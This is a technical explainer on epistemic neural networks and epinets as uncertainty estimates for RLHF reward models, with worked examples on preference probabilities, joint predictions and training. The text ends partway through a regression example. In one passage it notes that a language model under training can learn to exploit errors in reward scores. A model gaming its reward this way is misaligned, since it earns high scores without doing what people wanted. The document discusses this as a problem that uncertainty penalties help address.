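# Epinets and epistemic neural networks as uncertainty estimates for reward models

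## Background: reward models and the uncertainty a single score leaves out

An epistemic neural network (ENN) is a neural network that takes a random input alongside its ordinary one. Each value of the random input yields a different prediction rule, and training aims to keep all of these rules consistent with the data. If the rules give similar answers for an ordinary input, the data are probably sufficient for that case, but if their answers differ widely, more data would help. An epinet is a small network that turns an existing model, including a large pretrained one, into an ENN. Researchers at DeepMind developed both ideas around 2021 for learning agents and classifiers. Since 2024 several groups have applied ENNs to reward models, the networks used in place of human judgment when developers tune a language model.

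### How a reward model learns from choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model, which is a network that scores a response to a prompt, and then adjust the language model towards responses with high scores. They fit the reward model to people's choices on queries. Each query is a prompt with two responses, and a human rater chooses one.

Reward models usually reuse a pretrained transformer language model without its final layer, which converts the network's internal vector into probabilities for the next word. The remaining network, called the backbone, turns a prompt and response into a vector, the last-layer embedding. A head, which is a much smaller network with random starting weights, then maps that vector to one number, the reward. Designs differ in how much of the network is trained on raters' choices. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*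 (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained a backbone of about nine billion parameters together with its head. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) froze the backbone, so only the head learned from the choices.

Raters supply choices, not scores, so training needs a formula that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the first response has reward r and the second has reward r', the predicted probability that a rater chooses the first is

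exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(r')).

If the rewards are 1.2 and 0.2, then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, so the predicted probability is 3.32 / 4.54, or 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so scores of 6.2 and 5.2 also give 0.73.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first response and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. The size of the resulting correction, measured on the gap between the two rewards, equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Over many thousands of queries, these corrections teach the model how to score responses.

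A reward model that outputs a single score gives a point estimate, with no measure of its uncertainty. *RewardUQ*, a 2026 ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, criticizes such models for not accounting for the fact that any preference dataset is a finite sample from the enormous domain of natural language.

### Two readings of an even prediction

Equal rewards give a predicted probability of 0.5, and that number has two quite different explanations.

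A reward model may predict a 0.5 probability that people prefer one response to another because raters are split. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. If a thousand more people were asked, about half would still choose each response. But the model may also predict 0.5 because its training queries barely covered the prompt's subject, so it could not learn which response people prefer. In that case, a few dozen labels might move the prediction to 0.95. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a drawing that people label as a rabbit or a duck. A network may assign 0.5 to each label because the drawing is ambiguous or because it was trained on too few drawings, and its output is the same in both cases.

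Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels that more data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove. The split over verbosity is therefore aleatoric, while uncertainty about the unfamiliar subject is epistemic. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for a program playing an arcade game that is new to it. Uncertainty about how the game works is epistemic, and playing reduces it. In Tetris, uncertainty about the shape of the next piece is aleatoric because the shape stays unpredictable however much the program plays.

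The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the network's inputs and on modelling assumptions. For a reward model that receives only the prompt and the response, a stable split between raters who prefer detail and raters who prefer brevity is noise. If the model also received a description of the rater, it could learn to predict some of that variation. *RewardUQ* follows the common convention that a single fixed reward function lies behind the choices and that all the randomness comes from the final draw between the two responses, with the Bradley-Terry probability. Under that convention, any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic.

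Other researchers let the reward vary from rater to rater and train the model to output a mean and a variance. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the variances from its version of this method reflected how divisive a response was among annotators, whereas ordinary single-score models gave similar rewards whether annotators largely agreed or diverged. Such a variance is useful, but it measures aleatoric uncertainty, so it doesn't show when the model is scoring a response unlike any in its training data.

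*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that a reward model trained on pooled choices cannot distinguish unanimous raters from evenly split ones. This seems too strong as a claim about the Bradley-Terry formula, since a well-fitted model would give 0.5 when raters are evenly split and near 1 when they are unanimous. The annotator study just mentioned does give the claim some support as a description of how trained models behave. Even with a better fit, however, the formula would not distinguish a split among raters from a lack of data.

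### Ensembles: disagreement as a measure of ignorance

According to the survey in *RewardUQ*, the predominant way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in reward models is to train an ensemble. An ensemble is a set of networks, called ensemble particles, fitted to the same data from different random starting weights, sometimes with a different resampling of the data for each. The particles learn to make similar predictions where training examples are plentiful, but keep more of their initial differences where examples are scarce. The spread of their predictions therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

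A small calculation shows what the spread adds. Take a query for which the ensemble's average prediction is 0.5. In one case every particle predicts 0.5. In another, half the particles put the first response ahead by 2 points of reward and half put it behind by 2, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The average is again 0.5, and a label with two equally likely outcomes, coded 0 and 1, has a variance of 0.25. A standard identity divides that total into two parts:

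total variance = variance of the predicted probability across particles + average over particles of p(1 − p).

The first part is epistemic uncertainty and the second is aleatoric. When every particle predicts 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25, so by the ensemble's estimate all the uncertainty comes from the raters. When half the particles predict 0.88 and half predict 0.12, the epistemic part is about 0.145 and the aleatoric part about 0.105, so more than half of the uncertainty is the kind that more labels should remove.

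The standard deviation of rewards across particles can be large even when the particles agree about which response is better. One particle might score a pair of responses 6 and 5 while another scores them 1 and 0. Their rewards for each response differ by 5 points, yet both predict a 0.73 probability that the first response is preferred, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its ensembles with a penalty that centres each particle's rewards around zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

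The spread of the particles' predictions is still only an estimate of uncertainty. Particles that share an architecture and a dataset can make the same mistake, and training may reduce the differences between them faster than the data justify. Dwaracherla and colleagues address the second problem with a penalty that keeps the weights near their random starting values, so that the particles remain somewhat different after training.

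The other difficulty is that ensembles need a lot of memory and computation. Ten complete copies of a nine-billion-parameter reward model have ninety billion parameters in total, and all ten have to process every response. Osband and colleagues observe that ensembles improve as models are added, at least when judged on joint predictions for several labels, but that limited computing resources often keep the number to ten or fewer.

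Ensemble members can share a backbone, which accounts for nearly all of a reward model's computation. The backbone then runs once, and many small heads use the resulting embedding. The 100-particle ensemble of heads that Asghari and colleagues built increased the parameter count by well under 5%. However, heads that share a backbone can differ only in how they map the embedding to a reward. If the backbone maps two importantly different responses to nearly the same vector, the heads will disagree little about how the two compare, even when data are scarce. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as a direction for further work.

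### The ENN interface

An ordinary network computes a function f(x), where x is the input. An ENN, as Osband and colleagues define it, has two components:

- a function f(x, z) with trainable weights, whose output depends on the input x and on an epistemic index z;
- a reference distribution, from which one draws z.

The index z carries no information about the input x. The designer fixes its distribution in advance, typically as uniform over a finite set or standard Gaussian over vectors. Each value of z gives an ordinary function of x that is one plausible account of the data, so the variation in output across repeated draws of z at a fixed x expresses epistemic uncertainty about that input.

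For a reward model, x is a prompt with a response, and the reward becomes r(x, z). To predict a choice between two responses, one draws a single index z, scores both responses under it, and puts the two rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both scores need the same index because different indices would give scores from two different plausible reward functions, and the arbitrary offsets described above would dominate the comparison. Repeating the calculation over many draws of z gives a set of choice probabilities. Their mean is the overall prediction, and their variance is the epistemic part of the identity in the previous section.

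An ensemble of K particles fits this definition. The ENN's weights are the weights of all K particles, z is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to K, and f(x, z) is the output of particle z. An epinet is another kind of ENN, in which a small network takes z and features from a base network as input and adds its output to the base network's.

Lu and colleagues, who introduced the term "epistemic neural network" (ENN), conceded that ENNs are on some level "purely a notational convenience", since existing uncertainty methods in deep learning, including ensembles, can be rewritten in the same form. They saw two benefits in using this form. The index shows explicitly which variation in a network's output represents missing knowledge, which the field had no consistent way to write down. It also lets designers train the whole family of functions with ordinary gradient descent, by drawing a few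 indices at each step and averaging the loss over them, where exact Bayesian updating would be impractical.

Osband and colleagues later proved that any Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, has an equivalent epistemic neural network (ENN). They also proved that some ENNs have no Bayesian equivalent built on the same base network, and the epinet is one of these.

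*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses an ENN to decide which preference data to collect, describes the ENN as representing a distribution over reward functions, where a standard reward model gives a single number. This is accurate, but it applies equally to ensembles and epinets, since the definition of an ENN covers both. The two main studies of ENNs in language-model feedback, by Dwaracherla and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues, both used ensembles of heads. Their results are evidence about ENNs in general and ensembles in particular, but neither study tested an epinet.

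### From learning agents to preference labels

The term comes from work on agents that learn by acting. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a tutorial on how such an agent should gather information, introduced notation for how a neural network records what the agent has and has not learned about its surroundings. The ENN paper followed in the same year and appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. It turned the notation into a general definition, introduced the epinet, and proposed judging ENNs by their predictions for several labels at once. The two papers share most of their authors, and members of the same circle later wrote both of the language-model feedback studies, so independent checks such as the one from ETH Zurich matter more.

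The move to reward models follows from a distinction that Lu and colleagues draw in their tutorial between learning in simulation, where data are abundant and computing power is the limit, and learning in a real environment, where the limit is often the supply of data. Collecting preferences is an example of the second. A language model can generate a hundred candidate responses to a prompt with some computation, but a person has to read and compare each pair that needs a label, and the answer conveys at most one bit. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* estimates that even well-resourced projects collect no more than hundreds of thousands of judgments. That is very few for the range of users and topics that a widely used model serves.

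When labels are this scarce, it matters which pairs raters are asked to label, and a point estimate is a poor guide to that choice. Choosing the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5 uses some labels on questions of taste, where raters are split and another label changes almost nothing. *RewardUQ* describes methods that similarly treat a small gap between rewards as a sign of uncertainty. An ENN lets the developer look instead for pairs on which the plausible reward functions disagree.

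Uncertainty estimates are also useful after the labels are collected. As the language model changes during training, it may produce responses unlike any that the reward model learned from, and it can learn to exploit errors in their scores. Some developers respond by subtracting a penalty from the reward where the estimated uncertainty is high, or by discarding those samples. The ENN studies of language-model feedback mainly use uncertainty to choose queries, and they report large savings in labels. Asghari and colleagues matched the performance of a conventional pipeline trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000, though the choices came from a simulated rater and the uncertainty estimates were only one of several changes to the algorithm.

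## Theory: why decisions need joint predictions

A marginal prediction is a probability distribution over the label of one input, while a joint prediction covers the labels of several inputs together. Osband and colleagues judge ENNs by their joint predictions, arguing that good decisions often depend on them and that even perfect marginal predictions can lead to bad choices. Much of the theory comes from a companion paper, *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021).

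### Two labels for one drawing

Take again the drawing to which a network assigns 0.5 for "rabbit" and 0.5 for "duck", and suppose that two people label it. If the drawing is ambiguous, one person's answer gives no information about the other's, and the joint prediction should be:

| | Second label: rabbit | Second label: duck |
|---|---|---|
| **First label: rabbit** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **First label: duck** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

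If instead everyone would give the same answer, and the network has too little data to predict which, the two labels always match:

| | Second label: rabbit | Second label: duck |
|---|---|---|
| **First label: rabbit** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **First label: duck** | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row and column in both tables adds up to 0.5, so the marginal predictions are identical. But if the first label is "rabbit", the probability that the second is also "rabbit" stays at 0.5 in the independent table and rises to 1 in the correlated one. A single label removes all the uncertainty in the correlated table, so that uncertainty is epistemic.

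A conventional network outputs one probability per input. Multiplying these probabilities gives a joint prediction, but always the independent one. An ENN multiplies the probabilities separately for each value of the index z and then averages the products:

P(y₁, …, y_τ) = average over z of [ p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z) ],

where τ is the number of labels. Suppose that every value of z gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.5. Each product is then 0.25, and so is the average, which reproduces the independent table. Now suppose that half the values of z give "rabbit" a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0. For two rabbit labels the products are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5. For one rabbit and one duck, every product is 0. This is the correlated table. Averaging before multiplying would lose the distinction, since the average probability is 0.5 in both cases.

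Most real cases lie between the two tables. In the ensemble from the previous section, half the particles predicted 0.88 that a rater would choose the first response and half predicted 0.12. The probability that two raters both choose it is the average of the two squares, about 0.395, compared with 0.25 if the labels were independent. The difference, 0.145, is the epistemic variance calculated there. For any two labels on the same query, the joint prediction gives the same information as the mean and variance of the choice probability across indices. Joint predictions for more labels, or for labels on different queries, give more information than that mean and variance.

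The joint log loss measures the quality of a joint prediction. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction assigned to the labels that occurred. If both people answer "rabbit", the independent table has a loss of 1.39 and the correlated table a loss of 0.69. If they disagree, the independent table still has a loss of 1.39, but the correlated table has an infinite loss because it assigned that outcome zero probability.

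The gap can grow quickly with the number of labels. Wen and colleagues compare two models of a coin. In the first, tosses are independent and each has a 2/3 probability of heads. In the second, the coin always lands the same way, and the probability that this is heads is 2/3. Both models give a 1/3 probability of tails on the next toss, but the probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 under the first and 1 in 3 under the second.

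### What marginal predictions can cost

Theorem 1 in the ENN paper states that some decision problems exist in which perfect marginal predictions lead to choices no better than random ones. The proof constructs such a problem. There are τ labels, each either +1 or −1. All of them are equal, and the two signs are equally likely. An action a is also a list of τ signs, and it earns

reward = 1 − ( (a₁y₁ + … + a_τy_τ) / τ )².

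The reward is 1 when the action matches exactly half of the labels, and 0 when it matches all or none of them. For τ = 2 the possible rewards are:

| Action | Labels equal | Labels different |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal signs | 0 | 1 |
| Two different signs | 1 | 0 |

The labels are always equal, so an action with two different signs always earns 1. A decision-maker who multiplies the correct marginal predictions, 0.5 for each sign, gets a probability of 0.5 that the labels are different. All four actions then have a calculated expected reward of 0.5, so the decision-maker picks at random, earning 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5.

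The result is weaker than its informal statement. With τ labels, the average reward from marginal predictions is 1 − 1/τ, so the shortfall from the full reward is 0.5 for two labels, 0.1 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. Choices based on marginal predictions are still no better than random, but in this construction random choices become nearly optimal as labels are added. The loss also depends on how the decision-maker breaks ties, because a rule that happened to favour mixed signs would earn the full reward.

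Wen and colleagues give a film-recommendation example that doesn't depend on ties. A service must recommend two of four films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types, and it succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. Users of one type almost certainly enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and users of the other type have the opposite tastes. One type enjoys film 3 with probability 0.73 and film 4 with probability 0.5, and these probabilities are reversed for the other type. The marginal probability that the user enjoys a film is therefore 0.5 for films 1 and 2 and about 0.62 for films 3 and 4.

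Someone who multiplies these marginals estimates a success probability of about 0.85 for films 3 and 4 and 0.75 for films 1 and 2, and so recommends films 3 and 4. That pair's true success probability is about 0.87. Films 1 and 2 together succeed almost every time, because whichever type the user is, one of the two films suits them. Only the joint prediction captures this dependence.

### A guarantee from good joint predictions

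Theorem 2 gives the positive half of the argument. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the amount by which a prediction's expected joint log loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction from the same data. For any decision whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the action and the τ labels, choosing the best action under the approximate joint prediction costs at most

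shortfall ≤ √(2 × expected KL divergence).

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, which limits how far two distributions with a small KL divergence can differ in the probabilities they assign. This limits the error in the expected reward of each action. An agent chooses the wrong action only if it overestimates that action's reward, or underestimates the best action's, by enough to reverse their order, so the loss is at most the sum of the two errors.

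The guarantee covers every decision problem of this form, including ones nobody had in mind during training, but it is loose. At a divergence of 0.5, the limit on the shortfall is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the theorem gives no information. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires a divergence of 0.005 or less. The divergence of a joint prediction is the sum of the errors made in predicting each label from the ones before it, so with ten labels the average error per label can be at most 0.0005.

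The construction behind Theorem 1 shows how far the bound can be from the actual shortfall. With marginal predictions, the KL divergence is (τ − 1) × ln 2, which rises from 0.69 for two labels to 6.2 for ten, while the actual shortfall drops from 0.5 to 0.1. A worse joint prediction therefore does not necessarily lead to a worse decision. The two theorems do not imply that ranking ENNs by joint log loss also ranks them by usefulness, so this has to be tested experimentally.

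The guarantee is also hard to use in practice, because computing the KL divergence requires the best possible prediction, which is unavailable for real data. Wen and colleagues therefore treat the divergence as a conceptual tool and evaluate models with the joint log loss. The two rank models identically because they differ by the same constant for every model. But the log loss alone doesn't measure how close a model is to the optimum, so a benchmark score isn't enough to calculate the guaranteed shortfall.

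*Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper by Wang, Sun and Grosse that Wen and colleagues quote, found that marginal scores almost entirely determine joint log-likelihoods in practice. This finding is compatible with joint scores being useful. Osband and colleagues explain that labels of randomly chosen inputs in a high-dimensional space are nearly independent, so a small random batch barely tests a model's joint predictions. Their benchmarks therefore repeat inputs within a batch, a method called dyadic sampling.

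### Decisions that produce the next data

The case for joint predictions is stronger when each decision also determines what the learner observes next. The standard model of this setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions and sees only that action's outcome.

Wen and colleagues give an example in which K − 1 of the actions give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability on every try, and the learner knows this from the start. The last action is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time. The marginal prediction for every action is 0.5. The best strategy is to try the last action first and keep choosing it if the reward is 1. Over a long run, the expected reward averages 0.75 per step, because the learner gets 1 per step if the last action gives 1 and otherwise switches to an action that averages 0.5. A learner with only marginal predictions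 cannot tell the last action from the others and needs a number of tries proportional to K to find it. A joint prediction for just two tries distinguishes them, since the probability of two rewards of 1 in a row is 0.25 for an ordinary action and 0.5 for the last one.

Choosing queries for raters has the same structure. An ordinary action corresponds to a query that splits raters, and the last action corresponds to a query that they agree on but for which the reward model lacks data.

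The paper also proves a general bound for a version of Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling is a method that draws one plausible account of the world at random and takes the action that is best under it, so that actions with a real chance of being best get tried. In this version the learner imagines τ rounds of outcomes for all K actions, infers the success rates that could have produced them, and chooses the action with the highest rate. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Over T steps it satisfies

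regret ≤ √(½ K T ln K) + ( K/√(2τ) + √(2ε) ) × T,

where ε limits the KL divergence of the learner's joint predictions at every step. The first term is the existing bound for exact Thompson sampling, and its average per step shrinks towards zero. The other two terms, which come from imagining only τ rounds and from errors in the joint predictions, do not shrink.

With ten actions, keeping the τ term below 0.1 per step requires 5,000 imagined rounds, and keeping the error term below 0.1 requires an ε of at most 0.005. No practical benchmark tests joint predictions on that scale, so the bound helps explain why good joint predictions improve decisions but is of little use for predicting how well a particular ENN will perform. Later experiments directly measured the relationship between the quality of joint predictions and the quality of decisions.

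### From labels to rewards

Reward models add a complication, because their output is a reward and the labels depend only on differences between rewards. For two responses with uncertain rewards r and r', the variance of the difference is

Var(r − r') = Var(r) + Var(r') − 2 Cov(r, r').

Suppose two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 1.9 = 0.1, so its standard deviation is 0.32. Someone who knew only the two standard deviations and treated the rewards as independent would calculate 1.41, more than four times the correct value.

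The error changes which queries seem worth labeling. If the first response leads by 1 point on average and the uncertainty is normally distributed, the probability that the second response is better is about 0.24 under the independence assumption and less than 0.001 with the correct correlation. Under the independence assumption, this query would seem worth labeling even though its answer is nearly certain, apart from noise in the rater's choice. Correlations should be high when two responses to the same prompt have much in common, because whatever the model has failed to learn about their shared features affects both rewards in the same way. An ENN accounts for the correlation automatically when it scores both responses under the same index.

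To turn a joint distribution over rewards into a joint prediction of labels, one applies the Bradley-Terry formula for each index, multiplies the resulting choice probabilities and averages the products. Rewards can be strongly correlated even when the predicted labels are not. In the earlier example, where particles score two responses 6 and 5, or 1 and 0, the rewards are perfectly correlated, but every particle gives the first response a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The labels of two raters are therefore independent, and the probability that both choose the first response is 0.73², or 0.53.

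The reverse step, from labels to rewards, is only partly possible. If we add the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 3, to both of the rewards with a correlation of 0.95, each reward's standard deviation rises from 1 to 3.2 and their correlation rises to 0.995. Their difference is unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so every prediction about labels stays the same. A good joint log loss on choices is therefore evidence that an ENN represents its uncertainty about comparisons well, but it provides no evidence about the spread of a single reward, which some developers subtract as a penalty when they tune a language model.

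### Joint predictions without an index

The theorems concern joint predictions and don't require an epistemic index. The probability of two labels equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. A model that updates after each label can therefore build a joint prediction from successive marginal ones, and if this works well, the index seems unnecessary. For the drawing, the model would predict "rabbit" with a probability of 0.5, update as if the first label were "rabbit", and predict again. A second prediction of 0.5 gives the independent table, and 1 gives the correlated table.

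Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, develop this idea for transformers that predict the next item in a sequence. They rely on de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, in which the order of the items does not affect their joint probability. According to the theorem, such a sequence behaves as if a hidden quantity were drawn first and each item were then drawn independently given that quantity. The joint probability is therefore an average, over the hidden quantity, of products of the items' probabilities, which is the same form as the ENN formula. An exchangeable sequence model thus contains an equivalent of the index that nobody has to specify.

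Ordinary transformers do not meet the condition, because they encode the position of each item. Of the remedies Ye and Namkoong tried, changing which earlier items the transformer can use for each prediction worked best. They tested the approach on deliberately simple examples and describe their contribution as conceptual rather than practical.

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, extend the idea to decision-making. Their sequence model receives a description of an action, such as the headline of a news article, and the outcomes observed so far. It then generates the missing outcomes one at a time, each conditioned on those before it. The average over the completed sequence is one plausible value of the action's quality, and choosing the action with the highest such value is a form of Thompson sampling. The learned model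 doesn't have to be exchangeable, though the regret bound assumes that the real process is.

That bound has the same general form as the one from Wen and colleagues, but its error term depends on the model's excess prediction loss over whole sequences of past outcomes, which training minimizes. Cai and colleagues point out that the earlier bound covers only binary outcomes and requires a particular divergence to be small, which a low validation loss does not appear to guarantee. Their own error term doesn't shrink with time either, because a model that wrongly rules out an action at the start never collects the data that would correct the mistake. This can also happen with an ENN that gives the same wrong answer at every index.

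The loss in the newer bound is the sum of the log losses of successive predictions, each given all the earlier outcomes, which equals the joint log loss. The objection therefore applies only to the need for an index, not to the case for joint predictions. Experiments by Cai and colleagues support this reading. They used one trained sequence model and varied only how it generated outcomes. Sampling a single next outcome for each action led to endless random exploration, because the choice kept responding to noise in individual outcomes. Averaging many independently drawn next outcomes led to almost no exploration, because the average was the model's best guess. Of the methods that sampled outcomes, only the one that fed each generated outcome back into the model explored effectively.

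Some evidence supports the method as an alternative to ENNs. In a simulation with ten actions, its regret was close to that of Thompson sampling given the true probabilities. On a news-recommendation task adapted from real click data, its intervals for the popularity of 2,280 unseen articles contained the true value about as often as they should, while those from an ensemble of 50 networks did so far less often. This comparison does not apply directly to reward models. The authors believe the ensemble did badly because it estimated uncertainty about the average article with a given headline rather than about the specific article. A reward model reads the whole response, so this gap should be smaller. The baselines also did not include an epinet.

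For reward models, an ENN's index is more practical than generating outcomes, which requires more computation and data from many past tasks. Cai and colleagues generated up to 500 outcomes per action for every decision, and acknowledge that this can take a lot of computation, whereas an ENN needs one draw of z to score every response under one plausible reward function. Their model also learned from long sequences of outcomes for thousands of past articles. A comparable model for preferences would need many past labelling tasks to learn how one label should change its prediction of the next.

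A conventional reward model cannot use the method as it stands, because its weights are fixed between training runs and it has no input through which an imagined label could change its next score. Retraining it on every imagined label would be possible in principle but very slow. Wen and colleagues prove a related result about learners that update their parameters one label at a time without going back to old data. To keep making nearly optimal marginal predictions, such a learner must retain nearly all the information in past data about the joint distribution of future labels. The theorem does not specify how to store that information, which could be done with an index or by keeping the whole dataset.

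Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, offer a further route without an index. They collect two independent labels for each input and train a model to predict the pair, so that it sees one label while predicting the other. If seeing "rabbit" makes the model raise its probability of another "rabbit", it had something left to learn. They define the epistemic variance as

p(y) × ( p(y again | y) − p(y) ).

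This gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the correlated table and 0 for the independent one. For the ensemble with predictions of 0.88 and 0.12, the second probability is 0.79 and the result is again 0.145. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated predictions of pairs also gives calibrated estimates of this variance, whatever the true process is.

Training a model to predict pairs of labels requires two labels for every input. According to a theorem in *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), a pair-predicting model trained with only one label per input can estimate total uncertainty but cannot divide it into epistemic and aleatoric parts. An ENN can divide it with one label per query, but relies on assumptions built into its design, such as how similar the rewards of similar responses should be and how much predictions should differ across indices before training.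 When those assumptions are wrong, the spread across indices can be wrong too. Johnson and colleagues show this for an ensemble fitted to a large dataset that contained a pattern too fine for its networks to learn. The particles converged on the same wrong prediction where the pattern occurred, and the ensemble reported almost no uncertainty there.

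## How an epinet is built and trained

An epinet adds a correction, which varies with the epistemic index, to the output of a base network. Osband and colleagues write the combined model as

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ( sg[φ(x)], z ).

Here μ(x) is the output of the base network and σ is the epinet. The epinet receives φ(x), a list of features from inside the base network, usually its last hidden layer. sg stands for "stop gradient", a restriction on training. The index z is a list of independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. Its length, called the index dimension, was 8 in the paper's small synthetic tests and 30 in its tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

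Because only the epinet depends on the index z, predicting under a thousand indices takes one pass through the base network and a thousand through the epinet.

### The learnable part and the prior network

The epinet adds together the outputs of two small networks. One is learnable. The other, the prior network, keeps its random starting weights throughout training. The learnable part is

mlp( [φ(x), z] ) · z,

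where "mlp" is a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers. Its input is the features and the index joined into one list. For a model with a single output, such as a reward, it returns one number for each entry of z, and the dot product with z turns these numbers into the correction. A classifier needs a separate set of numbers for each class.

Suppose z has two entries and the perceptron returns 0.5 and −1 for some response. The learnable correction is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 when z = (1, 0.4). If the perceptron returned the same two numbers when z = (−1, 1), the correction would be −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. Ignoring the prior network, a base reward of 1.2 becomes 1.3 with the first index and −0.3 with the second. In practice the perceptron's output also changes with z, so the corrections can have a more complicated distribution than a Gaussian.

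Designers usually initialize the learnable part close to zero, so nearly all the variation before training comes from the prior network. Training adjusts the learnable part to offset the prior network's output where that output doesn't fit the data. Where there are no data, much of the prior network's variation remains, so the predictions differ from one index to the next.

The design of the prior network varies. In the synthetic tests, it consisted of eight tiny networks that took the input directly. It multiplied each network's output by one entry of z, summed the results, and scaled the sum by a tunable factor. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues combined a network that had the same architecture as the learnable one, but random weights, with 30 small convolutional networks that took the image directly. Direct access to the input helps if the base network maps two different images to nearly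 the same features, because a prior network that received only those features would give both images nearly the same value.

In *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, Muhammad and Lahlou (2025) tried a variant that picks one of the small prior networks at random instead of taking a weighted sum. This makes the prior behave more like an ensemble, with a limited number of distinct functions. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) treats the complexity of the prior network as another setting to test. It reports that existing methods for estimating uncertainty about future rewards, typically ensembles with or without random priors, remain brittle across environments.

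Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, and the base network's features affect the loss through both the base output and the epinet. The stop gradient blocks the route through the epinet by treating the features as fixed numbers there. The base network still learns from the errors of the combined prediction, but it doesn't reshape its features to suit the epinet. Osband and colleagues found that using the stop gradient more reliably produced models that performed well on new data. It has no effect when the base network is frozen, as in their ImageNet tests, where they trained the base network for 90 passes through the data and then the epinet alone for 9.

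### Roots in ensembles and hypermodels

Prior networks come from work on ensembles. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) added a different fixed random network to each particle. Until then, a common way to make particles differ was to train each on a different resampling of the data, but resampling cannot produce disagreement about things the data do not contain. If an agent has only received rewards of zero, every resampled dataset consists of zeros, and all the particles may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. A particle with a fixed random network has to learn to cancel out that network's output in the visited places, and it is unlikely to cancel it exactly elsewhere.

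Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hypermodels for Exploration*, replaced the separate particles with a hypermodel, a function that takes an index z and returns all the weights of a base network. In the linear version, the weights are a + Bz, where the matrix B has one row for each weight and one column for each entry of z. If the base network had nine billion weights and z had 30 entries, B would hold 270 billion numbers. An epinet keeps the Gaussian index but changes the prediction instead of the weights, so its size depends on the number of features it receives.

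The hypermodel paper also gives a practical reason for a separate prior network. Without one, the starting weights would have to be large to produce functions that vary enough, and gradient descent tends to train too slowly from large weights.

### The training loop

Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, attached an epinet to BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters. Each training step in their procedure has four parts:

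1. Choose a batch of labelled examples.
2. Draw several indices at random.
3. For every combination of example and index, calculate the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed label, plus a penalty on large weights.
4. Add up the results and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

Each training step for the BERT epinet used four examples and ten indices. The ImageNet epinet used five indices per step, and changing that number had little effect.

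The training loop calculates a separate loss for each index rather than one loss for the average prediction. Suppose a rater chose the first of two responses, and the model gave that choice a probability of 0.88 under one index and 0.27 under another. The average probability is 0.575, which gives a loss of 0.55. The separate losses are 0.13 and 1.31, which average 0.72. With separate losses, a bad prediction under one index gets a large correction even if the predictions under other indices compensate for it in the average.

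Training also makes the outputs for different indices z more similar, because the log loss is convex in the network's output before it becomes a probability. Replacing varied outputs with their average therefore never raises the total loss and usually lowers it. Without a prior network, the learnable part could reduce its loss by ignoring z.

### Why a loss on single labels can work

The training loss scores each label separately, but good joint predictions require the right amount of variation across indices. In an epinet, this variation comes from randomly perturbing the fitting problem. A small regression example shows how these perturbations can produce the correct result.

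Let an unknown slope ν have a Gaussian prior distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation equals νx plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. There are four observations at x = 1, with values 1.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, which add up to 4. Bayes' rule gives the slope a posterior distribution, meaning its distribution given the data, with

mean = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 and variance = 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.2.

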